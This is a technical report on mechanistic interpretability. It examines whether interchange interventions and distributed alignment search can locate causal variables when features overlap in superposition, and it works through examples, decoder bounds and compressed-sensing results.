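# Can linear subspace interventions locate variables stored in superposition?

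## Background: causal variables, state swaps and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its *activation vector* or *state*, written $h$. A layer of width $n$ has $n$ entries in its state, each the output of one neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network runs. They often suspect that the network computes some intermediate quantity, and they want to know which part of the state holds it. A common test is to run the network on two inputs, copy part of the state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the suspected algorithm predicts.

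Researchers usually transplant a linear part of a layer's state, which can be a neuron, a direction, or a plane of directions. But a layer may store more variables than it has dimensions, and then their directions have to overlap. It isn't obvious that swapping states can still locate a variable when its direction overlaps with others.

### A causal variable and a swap

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a small network that adds three numbers without error. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum $S$, keeps the third number aside as $w$, and then computes $S + w$. This algorithm is a causal model, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines as a set of variables, a range of values for each, and a mechanism that fixes each variable's value from the values of the others. The three numbers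 are input variables, the total is the output variable, and $S$ is an intermediate variable. In this report, a *causal variable* is an intermediate quantity in a proposed algorithm that researchers are trying to locate in the network.

On (1, 3, 5), the algorithm computes a partial sum of 4 and a total of 9. On (4, 5, 6), the partial sum is 9 and the total is 15. If we run it on (1, 3, 5) again but replace the partial sum with the 9 from the other run before the last step, the total becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

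To perform the same operation on the network, we have to guess where it stores $S$, for example in one particular hidden neuron. We then run the network on the *base* input (1, 3, 5), but set that neuron to the value it takes on the *source* input (4, 5, 6). This is called an *interchange intervention*, or swap. If the network outputs 14, that is some evidence that the neuron holds $S$.

A rival algorithm that adds the last two numbers first gives the same totals on every ordinary input, so watching the network add can't rule it out. The swap distinguishes the two algorithms. In the rival algorithm, the partial sums are 8 and 11, and transplanting the 11 gives 1 + 11 = 12.

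A single swap is weak evidence, so researchers run many and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. IIA is an average over a chosen distribution of base and source inputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that it equals ordinary accuracy if the base and source are always the same input. A network with perfect ordinary accuracy can still have a poor IIA, which means that it solves the task some other way or that the guess about the variable's location was wrong.

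### From neurons to directions

A wrong guess is easy to make, since nothing forces a network to give each variable its own neuron. The alternative is to look for a *linear subspace*: all the vectors that one can build by scaling and adding a few fixed directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The *orthogonal projection* $P$ onto a subspace sends a state $h$ to the nearest point $Ph$ in it, and the remainder $h - Ph$ is at right angles to the subspace. For a line along a vector $u$ of length 1, $Ph = \langle u, h\rangle u$, where the inner product $\langle u, h\rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With base state $h_b$ and source state $h_s$, a subspace swap gives the network the new state

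$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b - Ph_b + Ph_s.$$

Everything at right angles to the subspace stays as it was in the base run.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difference this makes with a network of two hidden neurons. It takes two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and has to output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, so the state is

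$$h = x_1(0.94,\ 0.34) + x_2(-0.34,\ 0.94),$$

and the network outputs "true" when the two entries of $h$ add up to more than 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. The proposed algorithm has one variable for each input and combines them with a logical "and".

With (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source, the algorithm predicts "true" after the variable for $x_1$ is transplanted. Swapping the first neuron gives the state (0.60, 0.94), whose entries sum to 1.54, and the network outputs "false". Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which is at an angle to the neurons, transplants the variable correctly: the state becomes (0.60, 1.28), with a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

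The swap along the direction matches the algorithm on all sixteen pairs of base and source. The neuron swap matches on fifteen, an IIA of 94%, even though the neuron mixes the two inputs. Leaving the base state unchanged would match on twelve, because most swaps in this task should not change the output. An IIA therefore means little unless we know which pairs were tested and what a trivial intervention scores on them.

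In this example, the correct angle was known in advance. In a trained network it is unknown, and *distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds it by gradient descent. *Distributed Alignment Search* (Laird, 2024) states the method's assumption that each causal variable has its own linear subspace, orthogonal to those of the other variables. Superposition gives reason to doubt that the subspaces are orthogonal.

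### More features than dimensions

A *feature* is a property of the input whose value the network stores, such as "the text is in French". Researchers have not agreed on a much more precise definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three definitions and leans tentatively towards "properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) allows any function from inputs to numbers. Features are part of how the network represents its input, whereas a causal variable is part of someone's hypothesis and may turn out to match one feature, several together, or nothing in the network.

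The standard picture of how features make up a state is additive. With $m$ features, where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the current input,

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i a_i.$$

The vector $a_i$ is the *feature direction*, which the network adds to the state in proportion to the feature's value. The features can be nonlinear functions of the input, but the map from feature values to the state is linear. In the two-neuron network above, the features are $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the directions are the two rotated axes.

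Those two directions are orthogonal, and a layer of width $n$ can hold at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions. If a weighted sum of such directions is zero, taking its inner product with any one of them removes all the other terms, so that direction's weight must be zero. The directions are therefore linearly independent, and an $n$-dimensional space contains at most $n$ linearly independent vectors. When $m > n$, at least two of the $m$ directions must therefore overlap, meaning that they are not orthogonal.

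*Superposition* is the storage of features along overlapping directions, typically more features than dimensions, in such a way that their values can still be read back. Both halves matter in the definition by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*: every feature in the set must have a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. (Elhage and colleagues' own criterion is narrower. It requires that the feature directions be linearly dependent, so two tilted directions in a plane would not count.)

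The price of overlap is *interference*. Suppose a linear probe $b_i$ reads feature $i$ by taking its inner product with the state. From the additive model,

$$\langle b_i, h\rangle = f_i\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\langle b_i, a_j\rangle.$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from the other active features. Garg and colleagues point out that this interference depends on the overlap between the *probe* for one feature and the *directions* of the others, so two features can have directions that are not orthogonal and still be read cleanly if the probes are chosen well.

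*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Three features have unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has inner product −½. The same directions serve as probes. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If all three features are active with value 1, the directions cancel and the state is zero. An input with no active features also produces a zero state, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

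Superposition depends on *sparsity*, meaning that few features are active at once. An input is *k-sparse* if at most $k$ of its features are nonzero. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of features that can be stored this way depends on $k$ and on the kind of decoder, but in high dimensions the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the width.

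These toy networks have independent features, but the features of real text are often correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia, and found that it gave related words overlapping directions, so that "December" partly activates "Christmas". This interference makes readings more accurate on ordinary data because the two words tend to occur together, but it seems likely to hinder a swap meant to change "December" and leave "Christmas" unchanged.

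A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*. Superposition is one explanation for such neurons, and rotation is another. Both neurons in the "and" network are polysemantic, but rotating the coordinate axes by 20 degrees gives each input its own axis, with nothing lost. No rotation can do this for the three directions at 120 degrees, because rotation leaves every inner product unchanged. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions, regardless of how the neurons look. For the same reason, a learned rotation can help a swap by correcting misaligned axes, but it can't remove the overlap between feature directions.

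That limit need not rule out the method. A task with two or three causal variables needs far fewer than $n$ orthogonal directions, so the network may well keep those variables orthogonal to each other. But the layer also has to represent other features, and these may overlap with the task's variables.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The additive model is an assumption about networks, usually called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Smith (2024), in *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, distinguished a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions, and the strong form holds that all or the vast majority do. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, sensibly arguing that finding more linear features does not rule out other kinds.

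Researchers have since found counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small recurrent networks that encode an item's position in a sequence by the magnitude of a vector rather than its direction. Other groups have found language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

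The problem with the weak form is that hardly any result could refute it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linearity is testable only once it names the model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a network trained on Othello moves. Linear probes for whether a square holds a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it holds *the current player's* piece or the opponent's reached 99%. Someone who had tried only the black-or-white probes would have concluded that the network did not store the board linearly. Likewise, a low IIA in a swap experiment may reflect a badly chosen variable as easily as a nonlinear code.

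### What "localize" can mean

When researchers say they have localized a variable in a subspace, they may mean that its value can be *read* there, that it can be *changed* there without disturbing other features, or that the network *uses* that subspace to compute its output. People sometimes conflate these claims. Assuming that a variable can be changed cleanly wherever it can be read does little harm when features are orthogonal, but it is a more serious mistake when they overlap.

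Suppose two features in a plane have directions $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The probe $b_1 = (1, -0.75)$ reads the first feature perfectly, because its inner product is 1 with $a_1$ and 0 with $a_2$. The probe $b_2 = (0, 1.25)$ does the same for the second. Each feature has value 1 when active. The base input has only the second feature active and the source input has both, so the states are $h_b = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h_s = (1.6, 0.8)$. Swapping the source state's component along $b_1$ into the base state gives $(1.24, 0.32)$. The first feature now reads 1, as it should, but the second reads 0.4, although it was 1 in both runs.

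IIA scores the output on one task, so damage to the second feature won't lower IIA if the task doesn't depend on that feature. A high IIA is thus weaker evidence for a clean change than it first appears.

A network does not necessarily use a value that can be read from a subspace and edited there. If all the weights leading out of the subspace are zero, editing the value never changes the output. Conversely, Shi and colleagues note that a later layer may use a feature without ever reconstructing its value accurately. They grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The second level requires accurate reading, and the fifth requires an intervention that changes behaviour *through the claimed pathway*. This last condition is demanding because a swap can produce the predicted output without showing which pathway carried the effect.

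According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues proved in 2024 that the direction a probe uses to read a concept and the direction one adds to change it can be unified if angles are measured with a suitably chosen inner product. But the proof covers only a model's last layer, just before it picks the next word, and an intermediate variable has to affect the computation before that layer.

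## How distributed alignment search learns a subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace whose swap changes the network's output in the way that a proposed algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues first tried it on the *hierarchical equality task*, which psychologists have used to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is the truth value of

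$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4).$$

The answer is "true" if both pairs consist of identical objects or if neither does. So AABB and ABCD are true, while BBCD and ABCC are false.

### The procedure

A researcher starts by writing down an algorithm and choosing a variable in it. The obvious algorithm here checks whether the first two objects are equal (the *left equality*), checks whether the last two are (the *right equality*), and compares the results. Suppose the researcher chooses the left equality.

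The next step is to build pairs of inputs and work out what the algorithm should output after each swap. Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, uses BBCD as the base and ABCC as the source. In the base, the left equality is true and the right one is false, and the reverse is true in the source. Transplanting the source's left equality into the base run makes both equalities false, so the algorithm outputs "true", which becomes the pair's label.

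The network then runs on both inputs, which gives the states $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen layer. DAS multiplies both by the same $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. DAS reserves the first $r$ coordinates of the rotated state for the variable, copies those $r$ numbers from $Rh_s$ into $Rh_b$, and leaves the other $n - r$ unchanged. It then multiplies the result by $R^\top$ to undo the rotation, and the later layers finish the base run from the new state.

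$R$ starts out random. Training adjusts it to minimize the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,\,s)} \log p\,(y_{b,s} \mid x_b, h_{\text{new}}),$$

where $x_b$ is the base input, $y_{b,s}$ is the label, and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the label after the swap. Gradient descent changes only $R$, and the network's own weights stay frozen. IIA can't serve as the loss, because it only counts hits and misses and so provides no useful gradient.

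Rotating, copying and rotating back is the same operation as the projection swap in the previous section. Let $U$ be the first $r$ rows of $R$. The procedure adds $U^\top(Uh_s - Uh_b)$ to the base state, which is how *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting language models by editing their states, writes the swap. Since $P = U^\top U$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of those rows,

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + P(h_s - h_b).$$

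*What is DAS doing?*, a set of research notes, checks this by hand in four dimensions. If the variable occupies the second and third coordinates, both recipes combine the base state $(a, b, c, d)$ and the source state $(e, f, g, h)$ into $(a, f, g, d)$.

When there is a single target, the last $n - r$ rows of $R$ never enter $P$, and rotating the first $r$ rows among themselves leaves $P$ unchanged. DAS therefore finds a subspace, and the individual axes it returns within that subspace mean nothing on their own. One can also train just $r$ orthogonal vectors instead of all of $R$. For a two-dimensional subspace of a layer with 512 neurons, that means training 1,024 numbers instead of about 262,000. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) run DAS this way in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind.

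### Which pairs can test localization

The proposed algorithm affects training only through the labels. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out that IIA depends only on the output the algorithm produces under the swap, not on its variables or mechanisms. If two algorithms predict the same outputs on every pair in the dataset, DAS can't distinguish between them, so the choice of pairs matters a lot.

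Pairs of inputs that differ only in the target variable, though natural to build, cannot test whether a subspace isolates that variable. Let $g(v, w)$ be the algorithm's output, where $v$ is the target variable and $w$ is everything else that matters. After a swap, the algorithm outputs $g(v_s, w_b)$. Whole-state patching, which involves no learning, replaces a layer's entire state with the source's. In a simple feed-forward network, the later layers receive only that state, so the network produces its usual output for the source input, which is $g(v_s, w_s)$ if it solves the task. When $w_b = w_s$, this equals $g(v_s, w_b)$, so the entire state passes the test. So does any subspace that contains the differences $h_s - h_b$, however many other variables it also carries.

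An informative dataset needs some pairs whose predicted output differs from the source's own output, to detect subspaces that carry too much, and some whose predicted output differs from the base's own output, to detect subspaces that carry too little. The pair BBCD and ABCC meets both requirements, because each input alone gives "false" and the correct swap gives "true". If the two equalities are independent and each is true half the time, a quarter of random pairs do. Over all random pairs, patching the whole state scores 50%, and so does leaving the base unchanged.

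A single pair can be more informative when the task has more possible outputs. *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023) uses the task $(a + b) \times c$, with $(2 + 3) \times 4$ as the base and $(1 + 2) \times 3$ as the source. Transplanting the sum from the source into the base should give $3 \times 4 = 12$, whereas patching the whole state gives 9 and not intervening gives 20.

Choosing input pairs carefully can also separate two candidate variables. Muratore and Mathis describe a multiple-choice question with options labelled X, C, P and A, where the second is correct, and another with options labelled K, B, Q and D, where the fourth is correct. If the first question is the base, transplanting the *position* of the correct option from the second question should produce "A", the base's fourth label, while transplanting the answer *letter* should produce "D". If both questions used the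 same labels, both hypotheses would predict the same output.

In a language model, whole-state patching may not reproduce the source's answer, because each layer holds a separate state for every token (a word or piece of a word). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that patching every position of a layer, or the final state just before the output, gives the full effect of changing the input. Patching a single position elsewhere may give only part of that effect. In their example, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and patching either word alone at an early layer moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. Researchers therefore have to measure the whole-state score at each site.

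### Choosing the site and the size

The researcher chooses where to apply DAS by picking a layer and, in a language model, a token position, and usually repeats the training at many sites. *HyperDAS* automates part of this choice with a second network that learns which token positions to use.

The researcher also chooses the subspace size $r$. At $r = 0$ the swap does nothing, and at $r = n$ it is whole-state patching, so with informative pairs a larger subspace is not necessarily better. Trying every size is impractical for a layer with thousands of dimensions, so researchers often try a few. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a paper on how models represent numbers, compares 16, 22 and 32 dimensions and tests whether the smaller two reach 90% of the accuracy at 32.

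Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, addressed this with *Boundless DAS*, which learns the size along with the rotation. Each variable $j$ gets a block of rotated coordinates that runs from a boundary $c_j$ to the next boundary $c_{j+1}$. During training the edges of the block are soft. Coordinate $i$ takes a share

$$M_{j,i} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - c_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right)$$

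of its value from the source and the rest from the base, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Because the shares vary smoothly with the boundaries, gradient descent can move them. The temperature $\beta$ falls from 50 to 0.1 over training. For a block from 0 to 100, coordinate 150 has a share of about 0.26 at the start and practically zero at the end. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every share to 0 or 1, which turns the operation back into an ordinary subspace swap. The price is that Boundless DAS has to train the full rotation, since it doesn't know in advance how many rows it will need.

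*Interpretability at Scale* applied distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions per state. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and the model answered correctly 85% of the time. An algorithm that checks whether the amount exceeds the lower price reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.90 at the best site, and one that checks both prices reached 0.86. Two rival algorithms, one of which computes the midpoint of the price range, reached 0.70 and 0.72. A random rotation gives about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and 0.60 for the rivals, so the rivals did only modestly better than chance.

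Where the search succeeded, each variable took up 5–10% of the state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, although a yes-or-no value could in principle be stored in one. The published loss has no term that rewards small subspaces, so the learned width is better read as a sufficient size than as the variable's actual size.

A search this flexible could also exploit accidental structure. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran it on a model with the same design but random weights. At some sites it reached 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common label, and this score fell to zero when they changed the prompts. In Alpaca, however, a subspace trained on one price range worked about as well on another (0.94 and 0.95). This is much better evidence that the model uses the subspace.

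### Results on hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers, each of 16 or 32 neurons, to solve the equality task. Random vectors represented the objects, and the networks reached 100% accuracy on objects they had not seen in training. DAS then searched each layer for two subspaces of $r$ dimensions each, one for each equality variable.

| Neurons in layer | $r$ | IIA, layer 1 | IIA, layer 2 | IIA, layer 3 |
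|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Best groups of neurons | – | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

These are scores on the training pairs, from the best of three runs. Chance is about 0.50.

The first layer clearly holds the two equalities in a form that DAS can swap, and groups of neurons score far lower. By the third layer the score is at chance, plausibly because the network has merged the two equalities into its answer. The perfect score should be read with caution because it uses eight dimensions per variable in a layer of sixteen. The two subspaces fill the entire layer, so the result divides the layer in half without singling out a small part of it. The scores of 0.88 with one dimension each and 0.97 with two are better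 evidence of where the variables are.

A high score for "left equality" could also arise if the subspace stored the first two objects and later layers compared them. To test this, Geiger and colleagues froze the learned rotation and trained a second one inside the left-equality subspace to look for the first object's identity. The IIA was 0.51, so this network seems to store the relation without the objects. They ran the same test on BERT, a language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace for whether one word entails another ("car" entails "vehicle", say) with an IIA of 1.00, but a second rotation inside it found word identity with an IIA of 0.97. This subspace therefore largely stored the two words rather than the relation between them, which shows that a perfect IIA isn't enough to determine which variable a subspace holds.

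They also ran DAS on random, untrained networks, which perform at chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, since a wide enough layer has many directions that happen to fit.

### Four assumptions

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a test of the hypothesis that one can transform the state into a vector of the same length that consists of orthogonal subspaces, one for each variable. This hypothesis combines four assumptions, and IIA may be low because one of them is false rather than because the variable is absent.

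*The map is linear.* $R$ is a matrix, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that a variable stored along a curved surface would give an imperfect IIA. They suggest that an invertible nonlinear map could replace the rotation, although such maps have their own problems.

*The parts are orthogonal.* Independent causal variables don't need orthogonal directions, though Laird justifies this restriction by their independence. Independence concerns which combinations of values can occur and doesn't constrain the angles between directions. The two features with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the previous section can vary independently even though their directions are 53 degrees apart. Geiger and colleagues' more practical reason is that an orthogonal matrix restricts the search to rotations and excludes scaling. A linear method could drop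 the restriction by replacing $R$ with an invertible matrix. The swap would then use an *oblique* projection, which reads along one direction and writes along another. In the earlier example, reading with the probe $b_1$ and writing along $a_1$ would set the first feature correctly and leave the second at 1.

The rotated state has $n$ coordinates, and each belongs to at most one variable, so the variables' subspaces together use at most $n$ dimensions. If every variable needed 5–10% of the state, as in Alpaca, a single rotation would have room for only 10 to 20 variables. This limit applies only when one rotation has to hold all the variables, because separate runs of DAS can return overlapping subspaces for different variables.

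Training fixes a single $R$ and a single block of coordinates for all pairs of inputs. Mueller and colleagues allow the token position to depend on the input, but the projection within the state stays the same. Under superposition, interference varies with which features are active, and a fixed projection cannot adjust to that.

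## How many overlapping features can be read back, and by what decoder

A subspace swap takes a linear reading of the source state, $Ph_s$, and writes it into the base state. If that reading mixes the variable with other active features, the swap copies the mixture. So before looking at what a swap changes, it helps to know how well any method can read a feature whose direction overlaps with others.

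The number of overlapping features that can be read back depends on the *decoder*, the function that turns a state back into feature values, and on whether the decoder has to work on every input or only on most of them.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, with two features and one neuron. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Their directions are $+1$ and $-1$, so the state is $h = f_1 - f_2$.

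A linear decoder predicts $f_1$ as a constant plus a multiple of $h$. The share of variance that the best such prediction explains, written $R^2$, is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$:

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_1, h)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(h)} = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The same goes for $f_2$. Since $p$ cancels, making the features rarer doesn't help.

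A ReLU decoder reads $f_1$ as $\max(h, 0)$ and $f_2$ as $\max(-h, 0)$. Both readings are exact when at most one feature is active. When both are active, $h = 0$ and the decoder reads both as absent. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the mean squared error is $p^2$ and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.1$ this is 0.89, and at $p = 0.01$ it is 0.99.

Prieto and colleagues say that a feature in superposition is in *linear superposition* if some linear decoder recovers it with $R^2 \geq 1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed tolerance, and in *nonlinear superposition* if only nonlinear decoders do. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two features above are in nonlinear superposition whenever $p$ is at most 1/11.

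Linear superposition is nearly impossible for uncorrelated features when there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that if $m$ such features have equal variance and share $n$ dimensions, a linear decoder leaves at least $m - n$ features' worth of variance unexplained, so the average $R^2$ is at most $n/m$. Correlated features can exceed this limit. If their values vary within only $n$ dimensions of feature space, a linear decoder can recover all of them when their directions are suitably arranged, because the interference on each feature is then proportional to the feature's own value.

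Training can produce either kind. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks with a ReLU decoder on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the feature directions in a circle, as a purely linear network would. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in pairs of opposite directions, as in the example above, and relied on the ReLU.

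### How close to orthogonal the directions can be

For feature directions of length 1, the *coherence* $\mu$ is the largest value of $|\langle a_i, a_j\rangle|$ over all pairs of different features. If each probe points along its own feature's direction and all values lie between −1 and 1, each other active feature adds at most $\mu$ to the error. With at most $k$ active features, no reading is off by more than $k\mu$.

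Coherence cannot be arbitrarily small when $m > n$. The *Welch bound* is

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{m - n}{n(m-1)}}.$$

For three directions in a plane, the bound is ½, and directions 120 degrees apart attain it. When $m$ is much larger than $n$, the bound is close to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a layer of width 4,096 that is 1/64, so this argument can guarantee errors of at most ½ only when 32 or fewer features are active.

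Choosing probes that differ from the feature directions doesn't remove the floor on interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a short proof. With the probes scaled so that $\langle b_i, a_i\rangle = 1$, the $m \times m$ matrix of products $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ has a diagonal that sums to $m$. Its rank is at most $n$, so the squares of its entries sum to at least $m^2/n$. The diagonal contributes only $m$ of that, so the other $m(m-1)$ entries have an average squared interference of at least $(m-n)/(n(m-1))$, the square of the Welch bound.

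Random directions come within 0.05% of this floor, so being near it doesn't show that features are specially arranged. Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 released decoder matrices, most of them from *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), networks trained to rebuild states as sparse sums of directions from a dictionary larger than $n$. Even with the best linear probes, these matrices had 0.6% to 20% more interference than the floor. They also needed 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions did before at least one feature became unreadable by any linear rule. SAEs trained on a randomly initialized copy of the same model were within 0.7% of the floor, so the excess seems to come from what the model learned. Much of the theory below assumes random directions, so it may be somewhat optimistic about trained networks.

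### Sparse recovery

When $m > n$, infinitely many lists of feature values produce the same state. *Compressed sensing*, a branch of signal processing, studies when sparsity is enough to pick out the right one. Its standard decoder is *basis pursuit*, which solves

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^m |z_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^m z_i a_i = h.$$

The sum of absolute values is called the $\ell_1$ norm. Minimizing it tends to produce lists with few nonzero entries, and this minimization is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Searching directly for the list with the fewest nonzero entries generally requires trying an enormous number of combinations.

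With three directions at 120 degrees, basis pursuit recovers some values correctly and gets others wrong. The directions sum to zero, so adding the same number $t$ to all three values leaves the state unchanged. If the true values are (1, 0, 0), the candidates are $(1+t, t, t)$. Their norm, $|1+t| + 2|t|$, is smallest at $t = 0$, so basis pursuit returns the true values. If the true values are (1, 1, 0), basis pursuit returns (0, 0, −1), the candidate at $t = -1$, because its norm is 1 and the norm of the true values is 2.

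Knowing that features can't be negative rules out the false answer, and the true one has the smallest norm of those that remain. Reading along the three directions and applying a ReLU would return (½, ½, 0), the right features at half their values. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the remaining ambiguity by letting the three directions stand for red, green and blue. A point in the plane determines the colour as long as at most two of the three are present. Without that restriction, a dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔) correspond to the same point.

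Whether basis pursuit works therefore depends on the directions. When there are more directions than dimensions, some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If that sum involves only a few directions, we can move some of its terms to the other side of the equation and get two sparse lists with the same state, as happened with $a_1 + a_2 = -a_3$. Sums that involve many directions are not an obvious obstacle to basis pursuit.

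Candès and Tao turned this idea into a condition in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2005). The *restricted isometry constant* $\delta_s$ is the smallest number for which

$$(1 - \delta_s)\|z\|^2 \;\leq\; \Big\|\sum_i z_i a_i\Big\|^2 \;\leq\; (1 + \delta_s)\|z\|^2$$

holds for every $s$-sparse list $z$. When $\delta_s$ is small, any $s$ of the directions behave almost like orthogonal ones. The relevant size is $s = 2k$, because the difference between two $k$-sparse lists has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If $\delta_{2k} < 1$, that difference can't vanish from the state, so different $k$-sparse lists have different states. Basis pursuit needs a little more. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, cites the sufficient condition $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt{2} - 1$, under which small errors in the state also cause only small errors in the values.

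Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability at a width of order $k\log(m/k)$, which is linear in the number of active features apart from the logarithm. At that width, basis pursuit recovers *every* $k$-sparse list exactly. But the decoder must know the directions, and learning them from unlabelled states is a separate, harder problem.

### One linear map for every feature

A linear probe is much simpler than basis pursuit. It applies the same weights to every state, whichever features are active. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for probes of this kind to suffice. They require feature directions $a_i$ and probes $b_i$ such that

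$$\Big|\Big\langle b_i, \sum_j z_j a_j\Big\rangle - z_i\Big| < \varepsilon$$

for every feature $i$ and every $k$-sparse list $z$ with values between −1 and 1. They proved that a width of order $k^2\log m$ is enough and that a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ is necessary, with constants that depend on $\varepsilon$.

With a million features and 20 active at once, the formulas give a width of about 216 for basis pursuit. For linear probes, a width of about 5,500 is sufficient and about 1,440 is necessary. These figures use natural logarithms and omit the constants, so they are useful for comparing rates of growth, not for estimating real widths.

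The proof that $k^2\log m$ is enough uses random directions, which also serve as the probes. Each entry of $a_i$ is $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$ with a random sign. The inner product of two such vectors is an average of $n$ random signs, and the chance that it exceeds $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-n\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so for $n$ above $4\log(m)/\mu^2$, some choice of signs keeps every inner product within $\mu$ in size. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ keeps the total error $k\mu$ within $\varepsilon$.

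The lower bound is harder to prove because accurate reading depends on the overlap between each probe and the other features' directions, so it isn't enough to show that too many feature directions must crowd together. Garg and colleagues construct feature directions that are all nearly parallel but can still be read accurately. They add one long shared vector to every feature direction and a different one, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every probe.

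Their proof instead considers the matrix of products $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$, whose rank is at most $n$ and whose diagonal entries are close to 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, an $r \times r$ matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than $\eta$ has rank at least of order $\log r / (\eta^2\log(1/\eta))$. With $\eta = \varepsilon/k$ and $r = m/(4k+1)$, this means that if $n$ is below the claimed bound, every group of $r$ features contains a pair in which one feature's probe overlaps the other's direction by more than $\varepsilon/k$.

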